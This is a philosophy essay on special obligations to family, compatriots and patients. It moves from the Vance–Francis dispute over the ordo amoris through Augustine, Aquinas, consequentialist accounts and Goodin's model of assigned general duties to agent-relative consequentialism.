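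Pope Francis (2025) took up the same phrase on 10 February in his *Letter of the Holy Father Francis to the Bishops* of the United States, without naming Vance. "Christian love is not a concentric expansion of interests," he wrote, rejecting a picture very like Broad's circles. He said that people discover the true order of love by meditating on the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured foreigner, and on a fraternity "open to all, without exception". Francis accepted that a nation may defend itself against violent criminals and regulate migration. But he held that it must not do so "through the privilege of some and the sacrifice of others", and that mass deportation damages the dignity of people who have fled poverty or persecution.

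The phrase comes from Augustine, who defined virtue in *The City of God* as the order of love. In the first book of *On Christian Doctrine*, he wrote that people should love everyone equally but, since nobody can help everyone, should give special regard to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closest. He compared this to choosing which of two people to give something to when both have equal need and equal ties to the giver. The fairest way to choose would be to draw lots, and Augustine thought that being close to someone by chance settles whom to help in the same way. In the same book, he used the Good Samaritan to argue that everybody is a neighbour. Augustine therefore supports Vance's view that people should usually help those near them first, but his reason is equal love for all, which is closer to Francis's view.

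In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 26), Thomas Aquinas rejected as unreasonable the view that people should love everyone equally and differ only in whom they help. He thought love itself should be stronger for those closest to us. In his view, relatives come first in family matters, fellow citizens in civic matters and fellow soldiers in war. In question 31 he added that need can reverse the order, so that a man should help a stranger in extreme need before his own father if his father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer and another needier, no general rule can settle whom to help, which "requires the judgment of a prudent man".

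Aquinas supports Vance better than Augustine does, because Aquinas believed in a real hierarchy that includes fellow citizens, but he gives much less support to a fixed list in which the rest of the world comes last. Vance's question about Stewart's children doesn't show that a country resembles a family, even though nearly everyone agrees that parents owe more to their own children. Francis did not deny that parents have special obligations, but he said little in his letter about how to weigh them against a stranger's need.

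The list also fits the policy badly, because Vance put neighbours and community ahead of fellow citizens. A man who has lived illegally in an Ohio town for fifteen years, and coaches the children's football team, is a neighbour to the people on his street. By that order, they should care about him before an American in Alaska. Deporting him also differs from failing to help him. People who think they may give their spare money to their own children first do not usually think they may force other people's children out of their homes.

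The argument continued after Francis died in April 2025. Cardinal Robert Prevost had shared the column headed "JD Vance is wrong" on social media in February, as the National Catholic Reporter later noticed, and in May he became Pope Leo XIV. In his first exhortation, reported by the American bishops' conference in *Love for the poor is hallmark of faith*, Leo wrote that "in every rejected migrant, it is Christ himself" who knocks at the door. In *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, the theologian Stephen Pope (2026) criticised Vance's use of the idea and argued that any Christian ordering of love must give high priority to the very poor, at home and abroad.

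In his memoir *Communion*, published in June 2026, Vance wrote that Francis had helped to keep him focused on the Church's social teaching whatever their disagreements about policy, according to the National Catholic Reporter. InfoVaticana's *Más que una historia de conversión* (2026) reports that Vance found an April 2025 meeting with Vatican diplomats unsettling, and thought some of their objections too general to help a government with the practical difficulties of controlling migration. Aquinas might have sympathised, since he doubted that general rules could decide such cases, but his doubt applies equally to a rule that puts fellow citizens first.

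## Deriving special obligations from the general good

Augustine thought that people should love everyone equally but mostly help those close to them. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, usually reach the same practical conclusion. They give a stranger's happiness the same weight as their own child's, but argue that total happiness will be greater if parents look after their own children.

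We can test this argument on a case from Michael Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Bloggs can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger, who would buy something that did him slightly more good. Suppose the child would gain 10 units of well-being from the money and the stranger 11. Ordinarily, if the stranger got the money, the child might be hurt (a loss of 3 units) and Bloggs would miss the pleasure of treating him (a loss of 1), so the overall gain would be only 7 units. But Smith stipulates that Bloggs believes the consequences are otherwise identical. In that case, a theory that counts everyone equally seems to favour the stranger.

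### Sidgwick's grounds

The classic utilitarian defence of special obligations is in Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick complained that critics had misread Jeremy Bentham's formula that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. The formula means that one person's happiness adds as much to the total as another's. It doesn't require people to help everyone equally, and helping some more than others may well make the total larger.

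One reason for this is affection. Sidgwick thought that people get their most intense and valued pleasures from loving others and acting on that love, and that the pleasure grows when the love is returned. He also thought affection makes help more effective, because people who love someone take the trouble to find out what he needs, and their sympathy helps them understand it. He worried that charity could make people idle, but thought help given with real affection was much less likely to do so.

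Sidgwick argued that utilitarians should encourage affection for particular people rather than a love of all humanity, because most people can feel strongly about only a few others. If they suppressed those feelings, they would be left with what Aristotle called "a watery kindness", too weak to counteract self-love. Sidgwick also thought that family affection was the best training for a wider benevolence. He admitted that it sometimes conflicts with the general happiness, and wanted people to cultivate their feelings in ways that would reduce the conflict.

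Because family affection is normal, people also expect help from their relatives and are hurt when it does not come. Even where affection is missing, somebody has to feed and educate children, and Sidgwick reported the common belief that families are the best or only known way to do this.

These grounds support requirements and not just permissions. If feeding his son is the best thing a father can do, he must do it. But the grounds are not equally strong. Expectation cannot support the practice on its own, since a son expects his father's help largely because people already think fathers owe it. It also gives the wrong result when a father has always neglected his son. The boy has learned to expect nothing, so on this ground his father has less reason to start looking after him.

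Sidgwick added that most people lack the power or knowledge to do much good to more than a few others. This is less convincing now that someone with an ordinary salary can pay for medicine on another continent in a few minutes. The point about knowledge holds up better, since no charity can tell a mother whether her son wants to talk after a bad day or be left alone.

Sidgwick also noticed that when people argue about exactly what parents owe their children, each side predicts how its proposed rule would affect human happiness. He took this as a sign that common sense morality is implicitly utilitarian. But people who think that parents simply owe their children care would argue the same way, because they too need to know what is good for children. These disputes are about what the obligation requires, and people can have them without agreeing on where it comes from.

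Sidgwick's grounds imply that Bloggs should give the money to his child, but only when the side effects are included. Sidgwick accepted this kind of result, writing that each of his reasons has some weight "while liable to be outweighed by others".

### A character that sometimes leads to worse acts

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a husband, John, whose reasoning resembles Sidgwick's. He explains his devotion to his wife, Anne, by saying that people should help each other when they are specially well placed to do so, and that he knows best what she needs. Anne might reasonably be hurt, much as the wife in Williams's rescue case might be if her husband had "one thought too many".

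Railton contrasts John with Juan, who says that he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who was most in need. He adds that he cannot always put his family first.

Railton separates a standard for judging acts from a method for choosing them. According to what he calls objective consequentialism, the right act is the available one that would in fact do the most good. Someone can accept this standard without working out the consequences before each act. A tennis player obsessed with winning may win more often once he becomes absorbed in the game for its own sake. Similarly, a sophisticated consequentialist wants to lead the life that does the most good, but doesn't insist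 on any particular way of making decisions. He can act out of love, provided he would try to live differently if he thought his life was morally indefensible.

Such a person will sometimes knowingly do less good than he could. In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but work in different places and meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, and he makes an extra trip to be with her. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton supposes that this would have done more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness, Juan's guilt and any damage to the marriage. Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly. But if Juan were the kind of person who could have stayed at home and given the money to Oxfam, he would have been less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and so might have done less good over his lifetime.

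The same reasoning applies to Bloggs. Suppose his devotion to his son leads him to pass up one unit of good on each of 20 occasions, but produces 200 units over the boy's childhood that a less devoted father would not have produced. Bloggs should keep his devotion because it produces a net gain of 180 units, even though all 20 acts are wrong.

Railton anticipates that people will find it odd to call Juan's trip wrong. He replies that "not right" here means only that it was not the best thing Juan could have done. He also suggests that we may really be reacting to the kind of man who would send a cheque while his wife was miserable. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because most people also think that Linda had a claim on Juan's company.

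Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that Railton misidentifies the problem. In their view, consequentialists make poor friends because they would end a friendship if they could do more good without it, even if they never think about this condition. Railton can answer that nearly all commitments have conditions. A woman may love her husband for his own sake and still leave him if he turns out to be a murderer. But if Juan is a true sophisticated consequentialist, his condition is much stricter. He is committed to the life that does the most good, so he would have to try to leave Linda if he became convinced he could do slightly more good on his own.

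### Acting on limited information

Railton judges acts by their actual consequences. He supposes that Juan knows the trip will do less good than the well, but people often have to choose without knowing which act would be best. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) argued that a moral theory should tell people what to do with the information they have. In his example, a doctor is treating a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A would relieve it but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. She should obviously prescribe A, although she knows it is not the best of the three. Jackson concluded that the right act is the one with the highest expected value. To calculate this, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given what the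 person believes, and add the results.

Jackson then argued that people can usually predict the effects of their actions much better when they concentrate on a small group. He compared two plans for policing the crowd at a football match. Under the scatter plan, each officer roams through the whole crowd, doing good wherever possible, because every spectator matters equally. Under the sector plan, each officer has special responsibility for one part of the crowd. Officers following the sector plan get to know their part of the crowd and where trouble is likely to start, and every part has someone watching it. They can still leave their sectors if things are going very badly elsewhere. The inspector chooses this plan because she expects it to keep more people safe, not because she thinks the spectators in a sector matter more to the officer assigned to it than to other officers.

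Probability can change what Bloggs should do. If he is 95 per cent sure that the money would benefit his son and 80 per cent sure that it would benefit the stranger, the expected values are 9.5 and 8.8, so he should give it to his son. If he is certain that it would benefit his son, he should still favour his son unless he is at least 91 per cent sure that it would benefit the stranger. But if the stranger stood to gain 50 units, a 21 per cent chance of benefiting him would be enough for Bloggs to choose the stranger. Jackson's argument therefore works well when the stakes are similar, but much less well when a comfortable family is compared with a starving one. It also gives people no reason to favour relatives they hardly know, such as the cousin whom John had not spoken to in years.

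According to Heydari Fard's *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (2018), Jackson also held that people's desires should match consequentialism's ranking of outcomes. Bloggs's desires do not, because he would rather his son have 10 units than a stranger have 11. Jackson can justify spending most of one's effort on one's family, but he has more difficulty than Railton in justifying a father's greater love for his own child. Heydari Fard objects that people do not fully control their desires, so Jackson's theory makes the rightness of a decision depend partly on luck. Few parents, for example, decide to love their children.

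### Making the partial act right

Sidgwick, Railton and Jackson must all say that Bloggs should help the stranger if he is sure of both benefits and there are no side effects. Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism can give a different answer. Hooker thinks its impartial basic principle "selects rules that allow considerable scope for partiality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If the best rules require parents to put their own children first, a parent who does so acts rightly.

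In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker compares codes of rules by asking how much good each would do if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up accepting it. He counts the burdens of teaching a code as well as the benefits of following it. A code that required people to care equally about everyone would do badly, because bringing up children to accept it would take enormous effort.

Bloggs can therefore give the money to his child even when this does one unit less good. Removing the side effects from his case does not change what would happen if parents in general accepted the rule. A more precise rule might be that parents should favour their children unless a stranger would gain more and nothing else depended on the choice. If people followed it perfectly, it would produce an extra unit of good each time the exception applied. But parents would rarely know when it applied, and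 children might feel less secure if their parents kept checking, so the simpler rule probably does more good.

Railton rejected rule consequentialism because an act can follow the best rules and still be disastrous, especially if other people do not accept those rules. Hooker replies that the best code would include a rule requiring people to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking other rules. The objection is also weaker here than in most cases, because most people already accept that parents should put their own children first.

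Critics also ask why someone who values rules for the good they do should follow one when breaking it would do more good. Hooker answers that he defends his theory because it fits people's considered moral judgements and gives them a single impartial justification, not because he starts from a basic commitment to doing the most good. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes ordinary convictions about special obligations part of the evidence for his theory. If people are also convinced that being someone's father is enough to create an obligation, Hooker needs a reason to accept their verdicts about cases but reject their explanation.

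### When the sums change

In another case, both options involve children caring for their own fathers, so the choice is not merely between family and strangers, as Bloggs's might seem to be. Suppose that Ruth can spend her Sundays either looking after her frail father or driving two neighbours to look after theirs. Each father would benefit by 10 units from his own child's care, and there are no side effects. Anyone who simply adds up the benefits will tell Ruth to drive the neighbours and neglect her father.

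Treating people's care for their own families as valuable in itself does not solve the problem. Jeske discusses a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Barry Maguire and points out that Ruth would then have to produce as much of this value as she could. This could require her to neglect her own father so that two other people could care for theirs. A consequentialist could instead give Ruth the aim that her own father be cared for, but then she and her neighbours would no longer share an aim.

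| Version | Bloggs, with side effects (10 or 7) | Bloggs, without side effects (10 or 11) | Ruth (10 or 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Help his child | Help the stranger | Drive the neighbours |
| Railton | Help his child | Help the stranger, though a father with the best character might not | Drive the neighbours, though a daughter with the best character might not |
| Jackson | Help his child | Help the stranger, if he is equally sure of both benefits | Drive the neighbours, if she is equally sure of the benefits |
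| Hooker | Help his child | Help his child, if the best rules put one's own children first | Look after her father, if the best rules put one's own parents first |

Sidgwick accounts for much of what people ordinarily do for their families, and Jackson adds a good explanation of why they should concentrate on a few people. Railton accounts for more of how they feel. Hooker comes closest to everyday moral judgments, and under his rules a father can owe care to his child, so that a neglected child has a special complaint. On Sidgwick's view, a father who neglects his son has failed to do the most good, and it is less clear why the son in particular has a complaint. Broad took common sense to hold that the relationship is the "ultimate and sufficient ground" of the obligation, and none of the four accepts this.

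The main objection to deriving special obligations in this way is that they disappear when meeting them would no longer do the most good. Jeske says that, on this view, people who can do more good by ignoring those close to them do not have even a prima facie reason to care for them. This goes slightly too far, because the 10 units that Bloggs's son would gain still count in favour of helping him, and if he is disappointed, Bloggs has a reason to make it up to him. But Bloggs would have the same reasons to help a stranger who would gain as much and feel as disappointed. On this view, the fact that the boy is his son gives him no further reason.

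Hooker avoids this result in single cases, but his rules depend on general facts in the same way. If all children would be happier raised by professional carers than by their parents, even after counting the burdens of the change, the best code might no longer require parents to raise their own children, and a parent might then have no duty to do so. This is a remote possibility, but it shows that Hooker's special obligations are derivative too.

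### Blameless wrongs

Richard Arneson wrote in 2003 that, for a sophisticated consequentialist, people sometimes ought to become friends even though this "involves disposing oneself to do wrong". He rightly saw no contradiction in this. A driver may sensibly form the habit of braking hard when a child runs into the road, even though in rare cases braking will cause a crash. Jeske agrees that the view is consistent, but objects that most people do not think friendship is bound to involve wrongdoing, even blameless wrongdoing.

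In *The Special Obligations Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) openly accept that a parent who can save either her own child or five other children ought to save the five. But she also ought to love her child and feel a special obligation to protect it, and these attitudes will probably lead her to save it instead. Following Parfit, they call this blameless wrongdoing.

They also suggest that people may rightly accept that we should teach and follow norms of special obligation, but wrongly infer that the obligations are part of morality's foundations. Utilitarians can accept the norms too, since they are good for children and for the adults who care for them. This mistaken inference could explain some of the resistance to utilitarianism. It explains less about Smith's case, which separates the usefulness of favouring one's child from the relationship itself, because many people still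 think that Bloggs should favour his son.

They also reply that utilitarianism already counts the child's well-being, so the dispute is only about whether the child should get even more weight. They think it is hard to be confident about such questions of degree. This is a good reply when the choice is between 10 units and 11, where a parent might well be unsure, but it is weaker when a life is at stake. Douglas Portmore, in a *Précis* of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, says that utilitarianism would require him to sacrifice his child's life for even the smallest increase in the overall good. He gave up the theory partly because he thinks people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires, and he could not believe he had decisive reason to make that sacrifice.

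Chappell and Meissner then argue that their critics face the same question. Almost nobody thinks that a parent may save her own child if a billion other children will die as a result. So anyone who gives extra weight to her own child has to say how many other lives would outweigh her child's, and whatever number she chooses will look arbitrary. Utilitarians who encourage partiality because it is useful can say that the threshold should be set wherever it does the most good.

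This advantage is real but limited. Many moral judgements involve weights that nobody can specify exactly, such as how bad a broken promise is compared with a broken arm. Some consequentialists have the same problem. Railton himself thought that happiness, knowledge, autonomy and several other things are good in themselves, and that the right act produces the greatest weighted sum of them. He would have to explain why friendship or knowledge should have one weight and not a slightly higher one.

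Other recent work has concentrated on motives. *The Alienation Objection*, from the same online textbook as Chappell and Meissner's article, distinguishes Railton's strategy from what it calls subsumption. On subsumption, a utilitarian's concern for everyone's well-being includes direct concern for each person, so she can help her husband for his own sake rather than for the sake of an abstract total. This makes her a warmer spouse than John was, but it does not give her a reason to put her husband before anyone else's.

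Miles Tucker (2022), in *Consequentialism and our best selves*, argues that consequentialists should recommend only the motives that will make the outcome best, and that a motive is a real alternative only if it is within our psychological control. This makes the theory less demanding for someone like Bloggs. He may be able to hand $100 to a stranger, but he probably cannot decide to stop caring more about his son, so he has not failed to choose a better motive. If he gives his son the money, though, an act consequentialist still has to say he should have given it to the stranger.

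## Special obligations as assigned shares of general duties

Sidgwick and Jackson relied heavily on people's feelings for those close to them and knowledge of them. That does little to explain obligations between fellow citizens, most of whom never meet. Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, started with citizens, but his theory also covers doctors and their patients. He thought special obligations were general duties that a community has divided among its members, much as Jackson's police inspector divides a crowd among her officers.

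### What a state may do only to its own citizens

People usually assume that anyone with a special claim on them should get better treatment than a stranger. But governments may do some things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners. Suppose the British government needs a private ship to supply troops in the South Atlantic. If it pays the owner, it may requisition a British-registered ship lying in Dutch waters. Except in an extreme emergency, it may not requisition a Dutch ship in British waters, even at the same price. Goodin found the same pattern elsewhere:

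| What the state does | To its own citizens | To foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Conscripts them | Allowed, even if they live abroad | Not allowed, even if they live in the country |
| Taxes income they earn abroad | Allowed, even if they live abroad | Not allowed if they live abroad |
| Dams a river, harming people downstream | Allowed | Not allowed if the river crosses the border |
| Lets factories emit damaging fumes | Allowed | Not allowed if the fumes cross the border |
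| Caps compensation for industrial accidents | Allowed | Not allowed for harm across the border |

One of his examples of a cap was an American law that limited the liability of companies running civilian nuclear reactors to $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, the limit would have applied to American victims but not Canadian ones.

In other ways, a state treats its citizens better than foreigners. It must protect them abroad and ensure they have basic necessities, and it may reserve the vote and many jobs for them. American law has at times barred foreigners from working as dentists, morticians and pool-hall operators.

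Goodin took these rules mainly from customary law, which he treated as a rough guide to people's settled moral beliefs because it reflects the judgement of many people over a long time. Some rows of the table are better evidence than others. The United States has conscripted foreigners who live there permanently, as Goodin acknowledged, and a government that lets a factory poison a town may be wronging the residents even if the law allows it. Few people doubt, however, that a state may tax its own citizens but not people who have no connection to it. Similarly, a mother may make her son do the washing-up or keep him indoors on Saturday, but she may not do either to the boy next door.

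### Why relationships do more than add to general duties

A state needs less justification for taking a citizen's ship than for taking a foreigner's. This conflicts with the natural idea that special relationships magnify general duties, which Goodin calls the "magnifier" model. Everyone has some duty not to let other people starve, and on this model a man's duty is stronger when the hungry person is his brother or his compatriot. The duty not to harm compatriots should be stronger too, just as Scheffler's trolley driver has a stronger duty not to harm his brother and must steer away from him. The state should then need more justification for taking the citizen's ship.

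A second view is that relationships create new duties. When Goodin leased a room in his house to a tenant, he acquired a duty to let the man live there, which he had not owed to anybody before. This "multiplier" model can explain why a state owes its citizens pensions that it does not owe to foreigners. But adding new duties should leave the old ones unchanged, yet citizens seem to have lost some of the protection that foreigners still have.

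Defenders of either model can point out that the obligations are mutual. A woman whose fellow citizens must defend her must also help to defend them, so a government that conscripts her is only making her do what she already has a duty to do. Citizens bear such burdens in return for benefits. Goodin thought this explained tax and conscription well, and might explain dams and fumes if everybody gained from such practices in the long run. But he argued that it turns both models into a theory of the state as a mutual-benefit society. Members of such a society accept sacrifices because they expect to gain more than they lose, and outsiders share in neither the sacrifices nor the gains.

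A society run on those principles would have the wrong members. It would have to give full membership to foreign workers who had contributed for years, such as Luiza in Leeds, which many states refuse to do. It would also have to exclude a child born with a disability so severe that she will always cost more than she contributes. Her parents could support her from their own share, but she would have no claim on anyone else. Goodin added that insurance would not help her, because people born without the disability have no reason to insure themselves against it. They might insure against having a disabled child, but that would protect them as parents and would not cover a disabled orphan.

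A mutual-benefit society would also have a duty to its members to turn away a boatload of refugees who seemed likely to cost more than they contributed, even if the refugees had nowhere else to go.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, a later reply to critics of such theories, argues that arrangements based on mutual advantage can protect vulnerable people, but concedes that this is not guaranteed. The reply therefore does not answer most of Goodin's objection, since most people think the disabled child has a claim whether or not the arrangement suits everyone else.

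The previous step in Goodin's argument is weaker, because he assumed that citizens could owe one another these sacrifices only in exchange for benefits. Someone who thinks that nationality or family creates obligations by itself can reply that a conscript owes service to her compatriots simply because they are her compatriots. The mother in the washing-up example isn't asking for repayment either. The table therefore shows that relationships give people authority over one another as well as stronger claims, but it does not show that this authority has to come from an exchange of benefits.

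### The lifeguard and the hospital

Goodin's own model starts from everyone's general duty to save a drowning person if they can. If only one person is on the beach, the duty falls on her. But if there are hundreds, none of them closer or stronger than the rest, they may all rush in and get in one another's way, so that several people drown instead of one. The solution is to appoint a lifeguard, who must go in when somebody gets into difficulty. The others should normally leave the rescue to her.

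The lifeguard has an obligation that the sunbathers do not have, but Goodin thought that all its moral force comes from the general duty to save people. Her appointment only determines who must act. Her employers presumably chose her because she swims well, but an equally good swimmer among the sunbathers has no such obligation, because nobody appointed him. Goodin called such special obligations "distributed general duties".

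Assigning each person a share of a general duty is often the best way to carry it out. Suppose 20 hospital doctors each work eight hours a day and have 200 patients between them. If every doctor divided her time equally among all the patients, each patient would see 20 doctors a day for 2.4 minutes each, or 48 minutes in total. If every doctor instead took ten patients, each patient would get the same 48 minutes from one doctor who knew the case. Some patients would get a worse doctor than others, but even they would be better off than if they saw all 20.

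Goodin gave several reasons for dividing work this way. People become good at what they specialise in, and nobody can keep the details of hundreds of cases in mind. Some activities also require each person to have an advocate. A criminal trial needs a lawyer who speaks for the defendant, and Goodin thought children's psychological development might need something similar.

He then applied the model to states. Swedish officials owe Swedes the same duties that everyone owes everyone, and citizenship determines which officials must carry them out for which people. A common language or mutual fondness may be a good reason to put people under the same government, just as strong swimming is a good reason to hire someone as a lifeguard, but it does not create the obligation.

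This also explains the table. A state that is responsible for all its citizens may ask some of them to make sacrifices so that all of them can prosper. It has no such responsibility for foreigners, so it should mostly leave them as it found them, and if it injures them, their own state may demand redress. The explanation works better for taxes than for fumes, since a state that always lets the same town breathe the fumes is looking after that town badly. Under international law as Goodin described it, a state also had to give foreigners on its territory a minimum of protection, even if it gave its own citizens none. This rule is hard to explain on the other models, but Goodin's accounts for it because the general duty to foreigners still exists after each state has taken charge of its own people.

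### When the assignment goes wrong

If the lifeguard is incompetent, her employers should replace her, but bystanders should not push her aside during a rescue unless she is clearly and grossly failing. Goodin compared this to two-level theories, such as rule consequentialism, in which people ordinarily follow the rules and discuss changing them at other times.

People also need the means to carry out the duties a scheme assigns them. Suppose two doctors have patients who each need one dose of a drug. The first has 20 patients and 100 doses, and the second has 80 patients and 20 doses. If each keeps her supply for her own patients, 60 people go without while 80 doses go unused. The first doctor cannot defend this by saying that the others are not her patients, because patients are assigned to doctors only so that everyone gets treated. Goodin made the same point about rich and poor states.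 He argued that states that cannot look after their people should get help, or that the boundaries should be redrawn.

Critics replied that a very poor country might then have to offer itself as a colony to a rich one. Goodin answered that this would follow only if the poor country's people cared little about governing themselves and the colonial power really looked after them. He suspected that the idea seems absurd because at least one of these conditions is never met.

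Some people have no one assigned to protect them. If a clerk admits a seriously ill man to a hospital and forgets to put him on any doctor's list, he becomes the responsibility of every doctor there. Goodin thought that refugees and stateless people are similarly the "residual responsibility" of all states together. The same applies to people whose government cannot or will not protect them. A state may put its own citizens first only on the assumption that everyone else has a state to do the same for them, so states must first make sure that this is true.

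But no particular state has to take in a particular refugee, and each can say that one of the others should. This is the crowded beach problem again, except that everyone holds back instead of rushing in. By Goodin's reasoning, states ought to agree on which of them will take which refugees, and a state that blocks every such agreement fails in its general duty even if it never turns anyone away unlawfully.

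Goodin argued that because special obligations get their force from general duties, they cannot override those duties. He also thought that present national borders match people to protectors very badly. He therefore concluded that it is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to give priority to compatriots.

### People who depend on us

The model grew out of Goodin's earlier theory, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), that people have special responsibilities to those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. He began with obligations few people doubt, such as those to family, friends and clients, and argued that vulnerability explains them better than promises or consent do. If so, people have similar responsibilities to many strangers, and public welfare services are morally on a par with what people do for their relatives.

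In this sense, a person is always vulnerable to somebody and to some particular harm. *The Vulnerability Principle*, an online essay on the book, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. He depends on any fellow passenger who knows how to resuscitate him, but hardly at all on a philosopher who does not.

The assignment and vulnerability theories fit together because giving someone a job often makes other people depend on her. Once a lifeguard is on duty, other people on the beach stop watching the water. In the Japanese article *Robert Goodin's Utilitarian Theory of Responsibility*, Murakami (2025) also connects assignment with vulnerability and says that readers tend to discuss assignment on its own.

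But people can become vulnerable to someone without being assigned to her, and then the principle may create too many obligations. Anna's father, who ignored her throughout her childhood, now depends on her for the comfort of making peace with her. The principle seems to give her a special responsibility to provide that comfort. The same result was a problem for Keller's account of what grown children owe their parents.

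Pettit and Goodin (1986), in *The Possibility of Special Duties*, describe what any such theory has to explain. A special duty binds only one agent. It can also require him to give someone a fairly unimportant benefit, even if other people miss out on equally or more important ones. Assignment explains much of this. A barrister may work on a shoplifting case while a more serious case in the next courtroom is going badly, because trials work only if lawyers stick to their own clients. Bloggs may give his son 10 units of well-being rather than give a stranger 11, provided the stranger has someone to look after him. If the stranger has nobody, he is partly Bloggs's responsibility too.

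### How well the model fits doctors, states and parents

The assigned-share model fits doctors best. A surgeon can hand her patients to a competent colleague at the end of her shift without abandoning them, as we would expect if the hospital has divided up the work. The model also explains why she owes careful treatment to a stranger, even if she comes to dislike him.

Patient consent seems hard for Goodin's account to explain. If a doctor's obligation to her patient is a share of the hospital's work, the hospital should be able to release her from it, but only the patient can agree to let a clinical trial choose his drug. Goodin could reply that everyone has a general duty not to experiment on people without their permission. This is plausible, since a doctor who had never treated the man would be just as wrong to enrol him secretly. It also weakens the case for thinking that doctors have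 an obligation to their own patients that doesn't derive from general duties.

The model suits states less well. David Miller, who thought that nationality itself creates obligations, objected that an efficient division of responsibility would not leave the badly off to look after each other and the well off to do the same. Goodin agreed, but regarded this as a criticism of existing borders, and one that his model supports. His reply is consistent, but it means that the model justifies giving compatriots much less priority than most people think they should have. The teacher in Gothenburg wanted to know whether she should help poorer Swedes before Rwandans. Goodin's answer is that she should if Rwanda's government has enough resources to look after Rwandans, which it does not.

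The model also covers officials' duties more fully than the teacher's. When Goodin wrote about what "we" owe foreigners, he meant the community acting through its representatives. The teacher should presumably support the Swedish state in its work and press it to do more abroad, but this ties her to other Swedes only through the institutions they share. The case of Tom and Luiza is easier. Britain is formally responsible for Tom in Spain, and Brazil for Luiza in Leeds. Since Britain is much better placed to protect Luiza, the model provides a good reason to make her a British citizen.

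Parents fit this account much less well. In a passage quoted in *Parental Responsibility*, Goodin wrote that somebody must take charge of a helpless baby and that society decides who, usually starting with the biological parents. This fills the gap in Brighouse and Swift's argument by determining which child each parent must raise. But a beach manager may replace a lifeguard with a better one, whereas most people would be horrified if a council moved a child from adequate parents to better ones.

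Goodin can say that children need one constant champion, and that only gross failure justifies a change. This is convincing for a six-year-old who already loves her parents, but less so for a newborn, who has hardly had time to get used to anyone, so Goodin has no ready answer to Gheaus's question about giving each baby to the best available parents. His model also does not easily explain what parents owe their children after being replaced. A lifeguard who loses her job owes the swimmers only what anybody owes them, but a father who loses custody of his daughter because of his drinking still seems to owe her an explanation, and a visit if she wants one.

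Goodin also considered whether well-off Swedish parents should send all their food to starving people in Africa, knowing that the welfare state will feed their children. He replied that one of our more important duties is to organise politically so that the whole community helps people without a protector, and that we need not try to do it all ourselves. This does not quite answer the question, since the food would do good while the community was still deciding what to do. He could have said more simply that parents who deliberately leave their children to the state are shirking, as a government would be if it cast off citizens who cost too much.

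Some of this mismatch may not have surprised Goodin. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), which reprints the article, he defended utilitarianism mainly as a guide for public officials. He thought private life needs more room for "uncalculating affection".

The remaining objection is that the model identifies who should have acted but not whom that person wronged. If a lifeguard falls asleep and a swimmer nearly drowns, the lifeguard has let down her employers, but the swimmer also has a complaint of his own. Goodin can answer that everyone owed the duty of rescue to the swimmer from the start, and the lifeguard took on the others' share. In a talk at Stockholm University, Goodin defended a similar view about the duty to let other people do their duty. He argued that it derives from the other person's duty, but that we owe it mainly to whoever that person was supposed to help.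 A crowd that blocks the lifeguard's way therefore wrongs the swimmer. Someone like Sidgwick can't answer the objection this way, because he starts from a duty that we don't owe to anyone in particular.

Even so, the assigned-share account covers only part of what a neglected child can complain of. Suppose a father takes no interest in his daughter, but her aunt steps in so early and so lovingly that the girl never lacks anything and is never in danger. The aunt has fulfilled the general duty to look after her. At eighteen, the daughter may still ask her father why he was not there, and telling her that her aunt did a better job would not answer her complaint.

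## Aims that differ from person to person, and whether they defeat themselves

If care for every father counts equally, Ruth does more good by giving her two neighbours lifts so that they can look after their fathers than by looking after her own. A consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by letting people rank outcomes differently. Each person's ranking could give extra weight to care for their own father. Ruth can then spend Sundays with her father because doing so brings about the best outcome in her ranking.

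The economist Amartya Sen explored the possibility that morality gives different people different aims in "Rights and Agency" (1982). In *Against Evaluator Relativity*, Regan (1983) explains that a morality based on consequences gives each person something to maximise. It is evaluator neutral if everyone must maximise the same thing, and evaluator relative if different people must maximise different things. Sen compared evaluator relativity to judging a mountain's beauty from different places. Everest may be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective.

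Sen did not recommend such a theory, but Douglas Portmore did. In *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* (2003), he defends the view that people should always bring about whichever available state of affairs is best from their own position. Philosophers now usually call such theories agent-relative consequentialism.

### Turning an obligation into a ranking

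A simple version for parents gives each parent *i* this formula for scoring outcomes:

*V*ᵢ = *w* × (benefit to *i*'s own child) + (benefit to everyone else), where *w* is greater than 1

The right act is the available act with the highest score. If *w* is 1.2, giving the $100 to his son scores 12 (1.2 × 10) and giving it to the stranger scores 11, so Bloggs should give it to his son. Ruth needs a similar formula for parents, with a weight above 2, because her father's 10 units must score more than the alternative's 20. These obligations are pro tanto, since a large enough benefit to strangers outweighs them whatever the fixed weight. They are also universalizable, as Regan accepts, because every parent uses the same formula with "own child" in it.

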